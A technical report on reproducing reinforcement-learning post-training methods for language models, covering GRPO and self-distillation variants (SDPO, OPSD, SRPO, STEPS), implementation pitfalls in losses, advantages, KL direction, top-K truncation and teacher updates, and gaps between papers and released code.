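# Reproducing published reinforcement-learning post-training methods for language models

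## What a post-training paper publishes and what a reproducer must supply

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It improves skills such as mathematics and programming, and it shapes how the model behaves. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning: the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A paper proposing a new method of this kind normally contains a formula for the training objective, a description of some experiments and a table of gains over an older method. Other researchers then try to reproduce the gains, using either the original code or a re-implementation written from the published description. The formula covers one step of a longer procedure, and the reproducer has to supply the others.

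### The training loop and GRPO

A run starts from a base model, which may already have had some instruction tuning, and repeats four steps:

1. The software draws a batch of questions from the training data.
2. The current model writes several answers to each question. Each complete answer is a rollout.
3. A checker scores every rollout. If the check is automatic, such as comparing a final answer or running unit tests, the score is a verifiable reward, usually 1 or 0.
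4. The optimiser updates the weights, and the loop begins again with the changed model.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the usual choice for the fourth step and the usual baseline for newer methods. It judges each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. Let $x$ be a question, $y_1,\dots,y_G$ the $G$ rollouts sampled for it, and $r_i$ the reward of rollout $y_i$. The advantage of that rollout is

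$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. (A programmer who divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54. The formula permits both readings.) If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing.

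The advantage then enters a loss, the quantity that the optimiser makes smaller. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, use a loss equivalent to this one:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1T\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\hat A_i\,w_{i,t},\ \hat A_i\,\tilde w_{i,t}\big),\qquad \tilde w_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

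Here $\theta$ is the model's current weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the weights that produced the rollouts. Rollout $i$ is $|y_i|$ tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Its $t$-th token is $y_{i,t}$, and everything before it is $y_{i,<t}$. The sum covers every token of every rollout in the group, and $T$ is the total number of those tokens. The probability that the model gives to a token in that context is $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ therefore measures how much the model's probability for that token has changed since it generated the rollout.

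Clipping limits this movement by forcing the ratio into the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a successful rollout gets no further push once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a failed rollout gets none once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Just after sampling, the old and new weights are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. It starts to matter when the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts. Papers use the name GRPO for versions that normalise, clip and average differently.

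### Self-distillation: SDPO, OPSD and SRPO

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a 2,000-token solution with one bad line, the 1,900 correct tokens get the same penalty as the tokens in that line. Self-distillation is meant to give each token its own signal without training a second model.

It uses one model in two roles. The student receives only the question and writes the rollout. The teacher is a copy of the same model whose prompt also contains privileged information: a correct solution, say, or an error message, which the model will not have in use. The teacher writes nothing. The software feeds it the student's rollout and records, at every position, the probabilities it would give to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With $z$ for the privileged information, the general loss is

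$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SD}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\,z,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big]\Big)\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb E$ is an average over questions, privileged information and sampled rollouts. $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Common choices are forward KL (KL(teacher||student)), reverse KL (KL(student||teacher)) and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the optimiser treat the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, the optimiser could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student, until the privileged information no longer made a difference. For stability, the optimiser normally treats the sampling of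 $y$ as fixed too.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n and receives the feedback "Don't include n." When the same model rescores its answer with that feedback in the prompt, the probabilities of a few tokens around the mistake drop, and the rest hardly change.

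Whether such a signal improves the student depends on the teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, for a single question with a pass/fail reward, an ideal teacher would push the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning does. This ideal teacher is the current model with its probabilities tilted towards rewarded answers. A model with a solution pasted into its prompt is not guaranteed to behave like the ideal teacher, and much of the disagreement over these methods is about whether it does.

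Three methods from 2026 differ in what the teacher's prompt contains and in which rollouts they correct.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, gives its teacher feedback from the environment, such as a runtime error, or a successful rollout for the same question. SDPO applies the teacher to every rollout, and a correct rollout serves as its own model solution.

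In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), according to Adhinarta and colleagues, the teacher's privileged information is the fixed reference solution that the dataset provides for each problem. The loss is a forward KL with a cap on how much any one position can contribute. OPSD corrects every rollout.

Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO) combines GRPO and SDPO. It sends an incorrect rollout to SDPO if another rollout for the same question succeeded and can inform the teacher. All other rollouts, including every correct one, go to GRPO. SRPO also gives less weight to positions where the teacher is uncertain.

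For the group of eight rollouts above, in which two are correct, the methods act as follows.

| Method | Extra material in the teacher's prompt | The two correct rollouts | The six incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No teacher | Advantage of +1.73 on every token | Advantage of −0.58 on every token |
| SDPO | A correct rollout | Match a teacher that has the rollout's own text | Match a teacher that has one of the correct rollouts |
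| OPSD | The dataset's reference solution | Match the teacher | Match the teacher |
| SRPO | A correct rollout | GRPO update | SDPO update |

In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented SDPO and SRPO as baselines for their own method, which applies self-distillation only to selected passages and only early in training.

### Three different tasks under one name

Researchers use the word "reproduction" for at least three jobs, and a failure means something different in each.

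The narrowest reproduction is to rerun the released code with the released data and settings. If this doesn't give the published numbers, the most likely cause is a problem with the release, such as a missing file, a changed library or a closed evaluation service, so the failure is weak evidence against the method. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found such a problem with FactAlign, a method for making long answers more accurate. The released evaluation used a version of its question set that had been regenerated in 2026, and this alone shifted the scores of identical weights by about 19 points. A successful rerun that only scores a released checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model, tests the scoring but not the training. FactAlign's checkpoint beat its base model, as published, but a model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves,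 without one part of the original data, did not.

Rebuilding a method in its original setting is harder. The base model, data and metric stay the same, but the reproducer writes the code or assembles the pipeline again. If the gain fails to appear, the original result may have been luck, the description may lack an ingredient, or the new code may contain a bug. The missing gain looks the same in each case, so only further runs, with one suspected ingredient changed at a time, can distinguish these explanations.

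The third job is to test the claim in a new setting. Hübotter and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of competitive-programming problems, when trained with SDPO, compared with 41.2% when trained with GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues first reproduced SDPO's overall gains on the original division of the data. They then trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, where SDPO did no better than the model before training. A failure of this kind doesn't invalidate the original measurement, but it narrows the claims that the measurement supports.

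Many published "reproductions" reimplement a method and test it in a new setting at the same time. Wang and colleagues wrote their own implementation of SDPO and also moved it from science questions, tool use and coding to mathematics, with the model's long "thinking" mode switched on. When their SDPO does badly, a reader cannot tell from that result alone whether the method works poorly in the new setting or their implementation differs from the original in some way that matters. Running the same code on one of the original tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

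### What researchers release

How much a reproducer must supply depends first on what is public. The checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, includes a question about whether authors provide data and code. Under its guidelines, the instructions should contain the exact command and environment needed to run the experiments, but reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. The answers therefore vary. *PRPO* (2026), which proposes reshaping the advantage token by token, has "No" for this question and a plan to release code and weights after acceptance. *C-GRPO* (2026), another variant of GRPO, comes with code for training, evaluation and baselines, launch scripts, and a file that lists the commands and settings. It does not include the trained adapters, the small sets of added weights that the runs produced, so outsiders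 with enough computing power can repeat the training but cannot score the models behind the published table.

The factuality study by Amatya and colleagues compares the release status of five methods. Three of them, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts. FLAME and FactAlign learn from sets of answers that their developers collect and rate before each round of training, so they do not quite fit the loop described above, but they have the same release problems.

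| Method | Publicly available | Where the released code departs from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Training prompts only | No code to compare |
| FactAlign | Code, checkpoint, scoring pipeline | Evaluates on a regenerated question set |
| KnowRL | Code, data for the first training stage, checkpoint | Learning rate ten times the paper's; adapter rank 128 where the paper gives 256; base model left as a placeholder |
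| FactGRPO | Code, data for the first stage, reward program | Gives zero weight to one term of the reward, the bonus for detail |
| FAITH | Code and most data | Trains the reward model for one pass over the data where the paper gives two, and runs reinforcement learning for 0.45 passes where it gives about two |

To reproduce FLAME, Amatya and colleagues had to build nearly everything. The reward models that rank its training answers were never public, and the commercial model that had judged its helpfulness was no longer available. The team replaced both with other models and retrained the 70-billion-parameter system. Both substitutions are reasonable, but either could have caused any difference in the result.

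When code contradicts its paper, the reproducer must choose between two specifications. In the KnowRL case, every run that Amatya and colleagues made at the released learning rate produced a model that refused nearly all questions, while a run with the paper's values and its full first stage did not. The released configuration is therefore probably not the one used for the published model, although nobody can check this from the checkpoint. The paper is not always the better guide, since code sometimes contains a working detail that the text omits. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about the discrepancies, and one had replied by the time they published. FAITH's developers sent the missing data for a final correction stage and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files.

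SDPO should be easier to reproduce, since Hübotter and colleagues published a repository, but Wang and colleagues describe their SDPO and SRPO runs as "re-implementations of the published objectives". They had a good reason to keep every method in one training setup, because differences in data, optimiser settings or answer length could otherwise explain a difference in score. Both groups used verl, an open-source package for reinforcement learning on language models, but their settings differed. Wang and colleagues allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens and froze the teacher in their main SDPO run, whereas Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change slowly during training. "SDPO" in a results table therefore refers to a particular configuration, and two such configurations can differ a good deal.

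### Training, validation and test data

A sound experiment needs three separate sets of problems. Researchers train the model on the training set. They keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose a configuration and which checkpoint of a run to keep. They use the test benchmark only for the final report. If they also use it to make choices, the reported score tends to be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

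Wang and colleagues' study has all three. They trained on up to 30,000 mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts collection and selected checkpoints by accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection, without using test scores. They then reported results on four mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

"Held out" can mean that whole problems were kept out of training, or only some of their test cases. In the original SDPO coding experiment, the model trained on all of the LiveCodeBench problems with half of each problem's test cases removed, and was then evaluated on the same problems with all their test cases. This checks whether a program that passes the tests used in training is correct, but it cannot show whether the model has improved on problems it wasn't trained on.

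The usual score in this literature is avg@k, also written mean@k. The model answers each problem $k$ times with some randomness, and the score is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{avg@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{q,j},$$

where $N$ is the number of problems and $c_{q,j}$ is 1 if the $j$-th answer to problem $q$ is correct and 0 otherwise. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts gets 25% for it under avg@16 and 100% under pass@16.

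Taking more answers per problem reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many of these papers use as a benchmark, has only 30. Wang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B on it at 76.25% under avg@16, with a 95% interval from 62.5% to about 88% to account for which problems happen to be in the set. A reproducer also needs to know the generation settings. In that study the model sampled at temperature 0.6 (a setting for how random its choices are) and could write up to 38,912 tokens. A score obtained with a shorter limit or without thinking mode could also be labelled avg@16, but it would be a different measurement.

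### What the description leaves open

Even careful papers omit details that a reproducer needs, or scatter them across the main text, the appendix and the code. A reproducer usually runs into these problems in roughly the order the work is done.

- **The loss as it actually ran.** The displayed SDPO formula uses reverse KL and the current model as teacher. A later passage on stability replaces these with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a slowly changing teacher. The teacher's prompt is open to two readings as well: the template of Hübotter and colleagues includes an error message only if no correct rollout exists, while Adhinarta and colleagues describe a coding teacher that receives both.
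- **Settings outside the formula.** Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used post-training library, lists settings for imitating published methods. For GSPO, a relative of GRPO, it takes the clipping values from the paper. For the weight of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which it sets to zero, the reference is a comment in a discussion on GitHub.
- **The search behind the chosen values.** A paper may give the winning learning rate without the others that its authors tried, or may tune the new method harder than the baseline. Wang and colleagues list the values they tested for SDPO and SRPO, which many papers do not do for their baselines.
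- **The rule for choosing a checkpoint.** The last checkpoint, the best on validation data and the best within five hours of training can give three different scores for one run, most of all when accuracy rises early and then falls.
- **The spread between runs.** Training the same configuration again with another random seed gives a somewhat different model. Adhinarta and colleagues trained four seeds for each coding result. Amatya and colleagues could afford only one run per method, so they cannot say how much of a gap between two of their models is chance.

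## Turning the published formula into a loss function

A programmer has to make several choices to implement the GRPO formula above, and published papers differ on most of them. A wrong choice rarely causes a crash. The model still trains and the reward rises for a while, but the run tests a slightly different method from the one being reproduced.

### Averaging the loss

The formula above adds up the loss of every token in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, print GRPO with a different average: first within each rollout, then across rollouts. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss of token $t$ in rollout $i$, the two versions are

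$$\mathcal L_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{sequence}}=\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}.$$

Suppose a group has two rollouts, one 100 tokens long and the other 900. Sequence averaging gives each rollout half of the weight, so each token has a weight of 1/200 in the short rollout and 1/1800 in the long one. Token averaging gives every token a weight of 1/1000, so the long rollout gets 90% of the total. If the short rollout is correct (advantage +1) and the long one is wrong (−1), the loss just after sampling is 0 under sequence averaging and 0.8 under token averaging.

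Sequence averaging penalizes each token of a wrong answer less as the answer gets longer, which can encourage long wrong answers. Some implementations avoid this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Hübotter and colleagues describe their baseline as using "fixed length normalization", but the formula they give for it divides by the number of tokens generated, which changes from batch to batch.

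A GPU often cannot hold a whole batch, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients, which can undo token averaging. If each micro-batch holds one rollout, and the code averages over the tokens in each micro-batch and then over the micro-batches, the 100-token rollout again gets 50% of the weight, even though the configuration file still specifies token averaging. The fix is to divide each micro-batch's summed loss by the token count of the full batch.

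### Scaling the advantage

The report's first formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while Hübotter and colleagues only subtract the mean. In the paper that introduced SRPO, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) include the division in their account of GRPO, but then describe a baseline with "unbiased advantage normalization". They took that baseline's settings from Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO paper, so it probably omits the division.

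Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each question influences training. In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.875 for the correct rollout and −0.125 for each of the others. With four correct, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 1.75 for the hard question and 4 for the balanced one, a rough measure of each question's effect on the weights. After division, the sums are 5.29 and 8, so the hard question's influence rises from 44% of the balanced question's to 66%. A very easy question, with seven of eight rollouts correct, gains just as much.

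Division also makes all the advantages larger. This matters little for plain GRPO, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a factor common to every gradient. But if a method adds a distillation loss to the GRPO loss, larger advantages give the GRPO loss more weight. SRPO has no coefficient for setting the balance between the two losses, so choosing the wrong normalisation changes that balance without changing any listed setting.

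### Clipping bounds and the KL penalty

Many recent versions of GRPO clip the ratio $w$ asymmetrically, allowing it to rise further above 1 than it may fall below. Wang and colleagues allow a decrease of 0.2 and an increase of 0.28, so the range is 0.8 to 1.28. The SDPO and SRPO settings tables list 0.28 for the upper value but give no lower one, and 0.2 is the natural guess.

The minimum in the formula is easy to omit when implementing it. It preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a token in a failed rollout has become 50% more probable ($w=1.5$, $\hat A=-1$), the minimum of −1.5 and −1.28 is −1.5, and training still pushes the token's probability down. Code that clips the ratio but skips the minimum would return −1.28, a constant with no gradient, so training would not correct the token.

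SDPO's science and tool-use runs take a single optimiser step per batch of rollouts, so clipping has no effect. The settings for the coding runs list a batch of 32 questions and a mini-batch of 1. Taken literally, these settings give 32 optimiser steps per batch, so the ratios could move away from 1 and clipping could take effect.

A KL penalty keeps the model near a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. Carrino and colleagues note that the penalty was originally part of the reward at each token and that later versions add it directly to the loss. The penalty affects the gradient through the advantages when it is in the reward, and directly when it is in the loss.

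The obvious way to code the loss version is wrong. Let $w_R=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the model's probability for a sampled token divided by the reference model's. The average of $\log w_R$ over the model's own samples is KL(model||reference), the right number for a log file. Its gradient, however, averages to zero:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

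A penalty coded this way adds noise to training without restraining the model. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives terms that have the right gradient when the rollouts come from the current model. The term is $\tfrac12(\log w_R)^2$ for KL(model||reference) and $w_R^{-1}+\log w_R$ for a version of KL(reference||model). A popular low-variance estimate of KL(model||reference), $w_R^{-1}-1+\log w_R$, differs from the second term only by a constant, so its gradient is the one for that version of KL(reference||model). The SDPO and SRPO papers avoid the problem by setting the penalty's coefficient to zero in their GRPO losses.

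### Which parts of GRPO matter

Carrino and colleagues removed parts of the loss one after another. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and at most 512 tokens per answer. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

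| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without ratios and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO with negative advantages set to zero | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Raw rewards, without ratios, clipping or group comparison | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

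Removing the ratios and clipping did no harm here. The small gains over GRPO are weak evidence of an improvement, because one more correct answer on one of the five benchmarks raises its score by 2.5 points and the average by half a point. On two Chinese benchmarks, the simplified loss beat GRPO by almost four points with each Qwen model but trailed it by 3.5 with Llama. Comparing rollouts within a group and learning from failures look more important. Without negative advantages, the smallest model ended up below its starting point. The 1.5B model also ended up below its starting point when trained on raw rewards, perhaps because every well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.1 and training reinforced it.

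All of these runs kept the KL penalty, so they give no evidence about whether it helps. They also used small models, short answers and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Hübotter and colleagues compared three treatments of the ratio, GRPO, CISPO and GSPO, at a larger scale on Qwen3-8B. CISPO limits a token's weight without cutting off its gradient, and GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. GRPO and CISPO both reached 41.2% on LiveCodeBench and GSPO reached 40.1%, but these scores are indistinguishable given standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.3 points over three seeds. Someone short of time should check the advantages before tuning the clipping, at least when the optimiser takes few steps per batch.

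### Forward and reverse KL

In self-distillation the largest choice is the direction of the divergence. Consider one position in a rollout. Let $p_v$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the teacher's. The model computes $p$ from raw scores called logits, $u_v$, and training acts on those. With the teacher held constant, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)}{\partial u_v}=p_v-q_v,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)}{\partial u_v}=p_v\,(r_v-\bar r),$$

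where $r_v$ is the logarithm of the ratio $p_v/q_v$, and $\bar r$ is the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary, weighted by the student's probabilities. The left-hand formula is for forward KL and the right-hand one for reverse KL.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-token vocabulary. The table shows the negative gradient of each loss with respect to each logit, with a column added for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

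| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.200 | +0.199 | +0.0075 | +0.0024 |
| B | 0.699 | 0.020 | −0.679 | −0.952 | −0.133 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.780 | +0.480 | +0.944 | +0.131 |

The teacher gives token A a probability of 0.200, but the student gives it only 0.001. Forward KL raises A's logit by the difference, 0.199. For reverse KL, $r_A=\log 0.005=-5.30$ and $\bar r=2.19$, so the bracket is −7.49. This is by far the largest of the three brackets in magnitude, but the formula multiplies it by the student's probability of 0.001, which makes the push on A about 27 times weaker than under forward KL. Reverse KL mostly moves probability between tokens the student already produces fairly often, here from B to C.

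Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with a mixture $m$ of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

The gradient of this loss also contains the factor $p_v$, so it barely pushes token A up, even though people often describe the loss as a compromise between the two KL directions. The pushes on B and C are about a seventh as large as under reverse KL, which matters when the software adds this loss to a GRPO loss. The mixing weight of one half is adjustable, and with any other value, a reader needs to know whether it applies to the student or the teacher.

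Neither forward nor reverse KL has been consistently better. STEPS, the method of Wang and colleagues, distils either key passages in correct rollouts or mistakes in incorrect ones. On Qwen3-8B, forward KL on key passages averaged 81.5% over five benchmarks, and reverse KL on mistakes averaged 80.1%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first averaged 58.5% and the second 60.2%. These comparisons change both the passages and the KL direction. When the team varied them separately on the smaller model, with one training seed per combination, forward KL did better on key passages and reverse KL did better on mistakes.

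### Three papers, two meanings of "reverse"

Papers use the term "reverse KL" inconsistently, so readers of different papers could easily implement opposite divergences. The SDPO and SRPO papers print the same formula, KL(student||teacher). Li and colleagues call it simply the KL divergence, then write that the divergence "may also be instantiated as the reverse KL". This implies that the printed formula is not the reverse KL, and a reader who takes the remark literally would code KL(teacher||student). This report follows Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who define reverse KL as KL(student||teacher).

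| Paper | Printed formula | Meaning of "reverse KL" | Divergence in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | KL(student‖teacher) | Apparently the printed formula | Jensen–Shannon for science and tool use, reverse KL for coding |
| SRPO | KL(student‖teacher) | Apparently KL(teacher‖student) | Jensen–Shannon |
| STEPS | Both, depending on the passage | KL(student‖teacher) | Forward KL on key passages by default |

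The confusion would not have affected Li and colleagues' own experiments, which used Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it can affect anyone who rebuilds SRPO from the text. Wang and colleagues' main SRPO run used KL(teacher||student), which matches neither the printed formula nor the original runs, although they chose it after trying all three divergences.

Programmers can also swap the KL arguments by mistake when writing the code. In PyTorch, which most post-training code uses, `kl_div(input, target)` computes KL(target||input), the reverse of the order in the call. The safest way to specify the divergence in a paper or configuration file is to write out the formula with both arguments.

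### Top-K lists and caps on the loss

The printed losses compare probabilities over the entire vocabulary, which for current models means more than 100,000 numbers per position for the student and as many for the teacher. To save memory, SDPO keeps only the $K$ tokens that the student considers most likely and merges all the others into one "tail" entry:

$$\sum_{v\in\text{top-}K}p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}+p_{\text{tail}}\log\frac{p_{\text{tail}}}{q_{\text{tail}}},\qquad p_{\text{tail}}=1-\sum_{v\in\text{top-}K}p_v,$$

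and likewise for $q_{\text{tail}}$. The tail looks like a minor correction, and a programmer might drop it. The loss would then have a gradient even when student and teacher agree perfectly. With reverse KL, that gradient pushes probability out of the top-$K$ list and makes the model more random. With forward KL, it pushes probability into the list and makes the model less random. Over hundreds of steps, either drift could look like a property of the method. Rescaling both lists to add up to 1 removes the drift, but then the loss ignores how much probability lies outside the list.

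Even with the tail, a short list changes what forward KL does. In the three-token example with $K=1$, only B is on the list, and A and C share the tail. The loss then includes the teacher's total probability for A and C but not its preference between them, so the gradient divides the push between them according to the student's probabilities. The push on A falls from 0.199 to 0.0023. With $K=100$, a token at 0.001 will often be on the list, so in practice the weaker push affects rarer tokens, which are the ones people choose forward KL for.

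Caps on the loss need the same care, because capping each vocabulary entry and capping each position give different updates. Wang and colleagues limit each entry's contribution to 0.05 before summing, and they credit the idea to OPSD. Adhinarta and colleagues describe OPSD's clipping as acting per position. In the example, the forward-KL contributions are 1.060 for A, −0.071 for B and 0.745 for C, 1.734 in total. An ordinary clamp at 0.05 on the total makes the loss constant, so the position has zero gradient. A clamp on each entry leaves only B's gradient, which pushes B's logit up by 0.006. This push has the wrong sign, because the teacher gives B a probability of 2% and the student gives it 70%. With Jensen–Shannon, all three entries exceed 0.05, so the per-entry clamp also gives zero gradient.

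The three-token example shows an extreme disagreement, and most positions in a real rollout are milder, but a cap has its largest effect where the teacher and student differ most. The original SDPO settings list no cap, while Wang and colleagues' main SDPO run has one. The cap alone is unlikely to explain their poor SDPO result, since their sweep also tried a cap of 0, presumably meaning none, and they report shorter answers and rising randomness across the sweep.

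### How the teacher changes

Because the teacher is a copy of the student, the code needs a rule for when the copy changes. SDPO's default is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

With this formula, a rate of 0 freezes the teacher at its initial weights, and a rate of 1 makes it equal to the student at every step. Many libraries instead specify the fraction of the old weights to keep, so 0 makes the teacher always equal to the student. Wang and colleagues' sweep table lists an "EMA rate" of 0 for SDPO, which could mean either, but another of their tables has the entry "frozen (EMA 0)", so 0 means a frozen teacher.

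The two readings have very different effects. Hübotter and colleagues compared update rules on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B and reported the best accuracy within 90 steps, over three seeds.

| Teacher | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always equal to the student | 36.1 ± 1.6 |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8 ± 0.7 |
| Moving average, rate 0.01 | 49.3 ± 0.3 |
| Mixture of initial and current teacher, weight 0.01 on the current one | 50.6 ± 0.9 |

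The mixture in the last row averages two teachers' log-probabilities instead of averaging weights. Training with a teacher that always equals the student eventually diverged. A misread zero could therefore lower the score by 12.7 points, more than the 7.6-point gap between SDPO and GRPO. Freezing the teacher lowers the score much less, at least on this task, so Wang and colleagues' frozen teacher is a defensible choice.

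Some methods can use a teacher that always equals the student. Liu and colleagues combine such a teacher with a verifiable reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they distil only on rollouts with a positive advantage. STEPS copies the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps during distillation.

The effect of the rate also depends on how often the code updates the teacher. At a rate of 0.05, the initial weights' share of the teacher halves after about 14 updates, and at 0.01 after about 69. If the code updates the teacher once per batch of rollouts, 69 updates take up most of an 80-step coding run. If it updates the teacher after every optimiser step, with 32 steps per batch, 69 updates take about two batches.

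Giving the teacher a separate copy of the weights also makes a forgotten stop-gradient harmless, because the optimiser does not train the copy, but the stop-gradient is essential when teacher and student share weights. Treating the sampled rollout as fixed is a safer simplification than omitting the stop-gradient. Hübotter and colleagues tried a gradient that includes each token's effect on later text and found no measurable gain, so reproducers can leave that effect out.

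### SDPO as printed and as run

Put together, these choices separate SDPO's displayed loss from the losses behind its results.

| Choice | Displayed loss | Science and tool-use runs | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | KL(student‖teacher) | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| Vocabulary | All tokens | Top 100 and tail | Top 20 and tail |
| Teacher | Current model | Moving average, rate 0.05 | Moving average, rate 0.01 |
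| Combining tokens | Sum over the rollout | Token average | Token average |

Only the coding runs use the KL direction shown in the published formula. For the other tasks, Hübotter and colleagues searched over forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, so the search did not include the published loss if "forward KL" has its usual meaning. The paper also describes a coding ablation that uses the 100 most likely tokens, while the settings table lists 20 for coding. A reproducer who wants the coding result should start with the table's value and test 100 as a variant.

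The paper also presents SDPO as GRPO with a different advantage, $\log(q_v/p_v)$, for every candidate token. Liu and colleagues add $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ to this advantage. Both versions give the same gradient, because the extra term is the same for every candidate token and a constant contributes nothing to the gradient once the loss sums over the whole vocabulary. Applying the advantage to only one token per position is a shortcut to avoid. In Hübotter and colleagues' ablation on coding, using only the student's most likely token did clearly worse than using 100, though it still beat GRPO.

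SRPO's group statistics have to be computed from all eight rollouts before routing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the only failed rollouts that reach the GRPO branch come from groups without a success, where all advantages are zero. The branch therefore never receives a negative advantage, and all correction of wrong answers has to come from the teacher. If a programmer routes the rollouts first and then computes advantages only among those sent to GRPO, the remaining rollouts in any group with a success all have reward 1. Their mean is also 1, so every advantage is zero. The GRPO branch then provides no training signal, and the training curves would look like those of SDPO restricted to failed rollouts.

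SRPO's weighting by certainty also depends on context. It multiplies the loss at each position by $e^{-\beta H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy (its uncertainty), then rescales the weights to average 1. With $\beta=1$ and two positions of entropy 0 and 2, the weights are 1.76 and 0.24. The paper defines the average over all tokens routed to SDPO, so rescaling within each micro-batch would give different weights. The entropy formula sums over the full vocabulary, but a memory-saving implementation may keep only the top 100 tokens.

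### Tests on toy inputs

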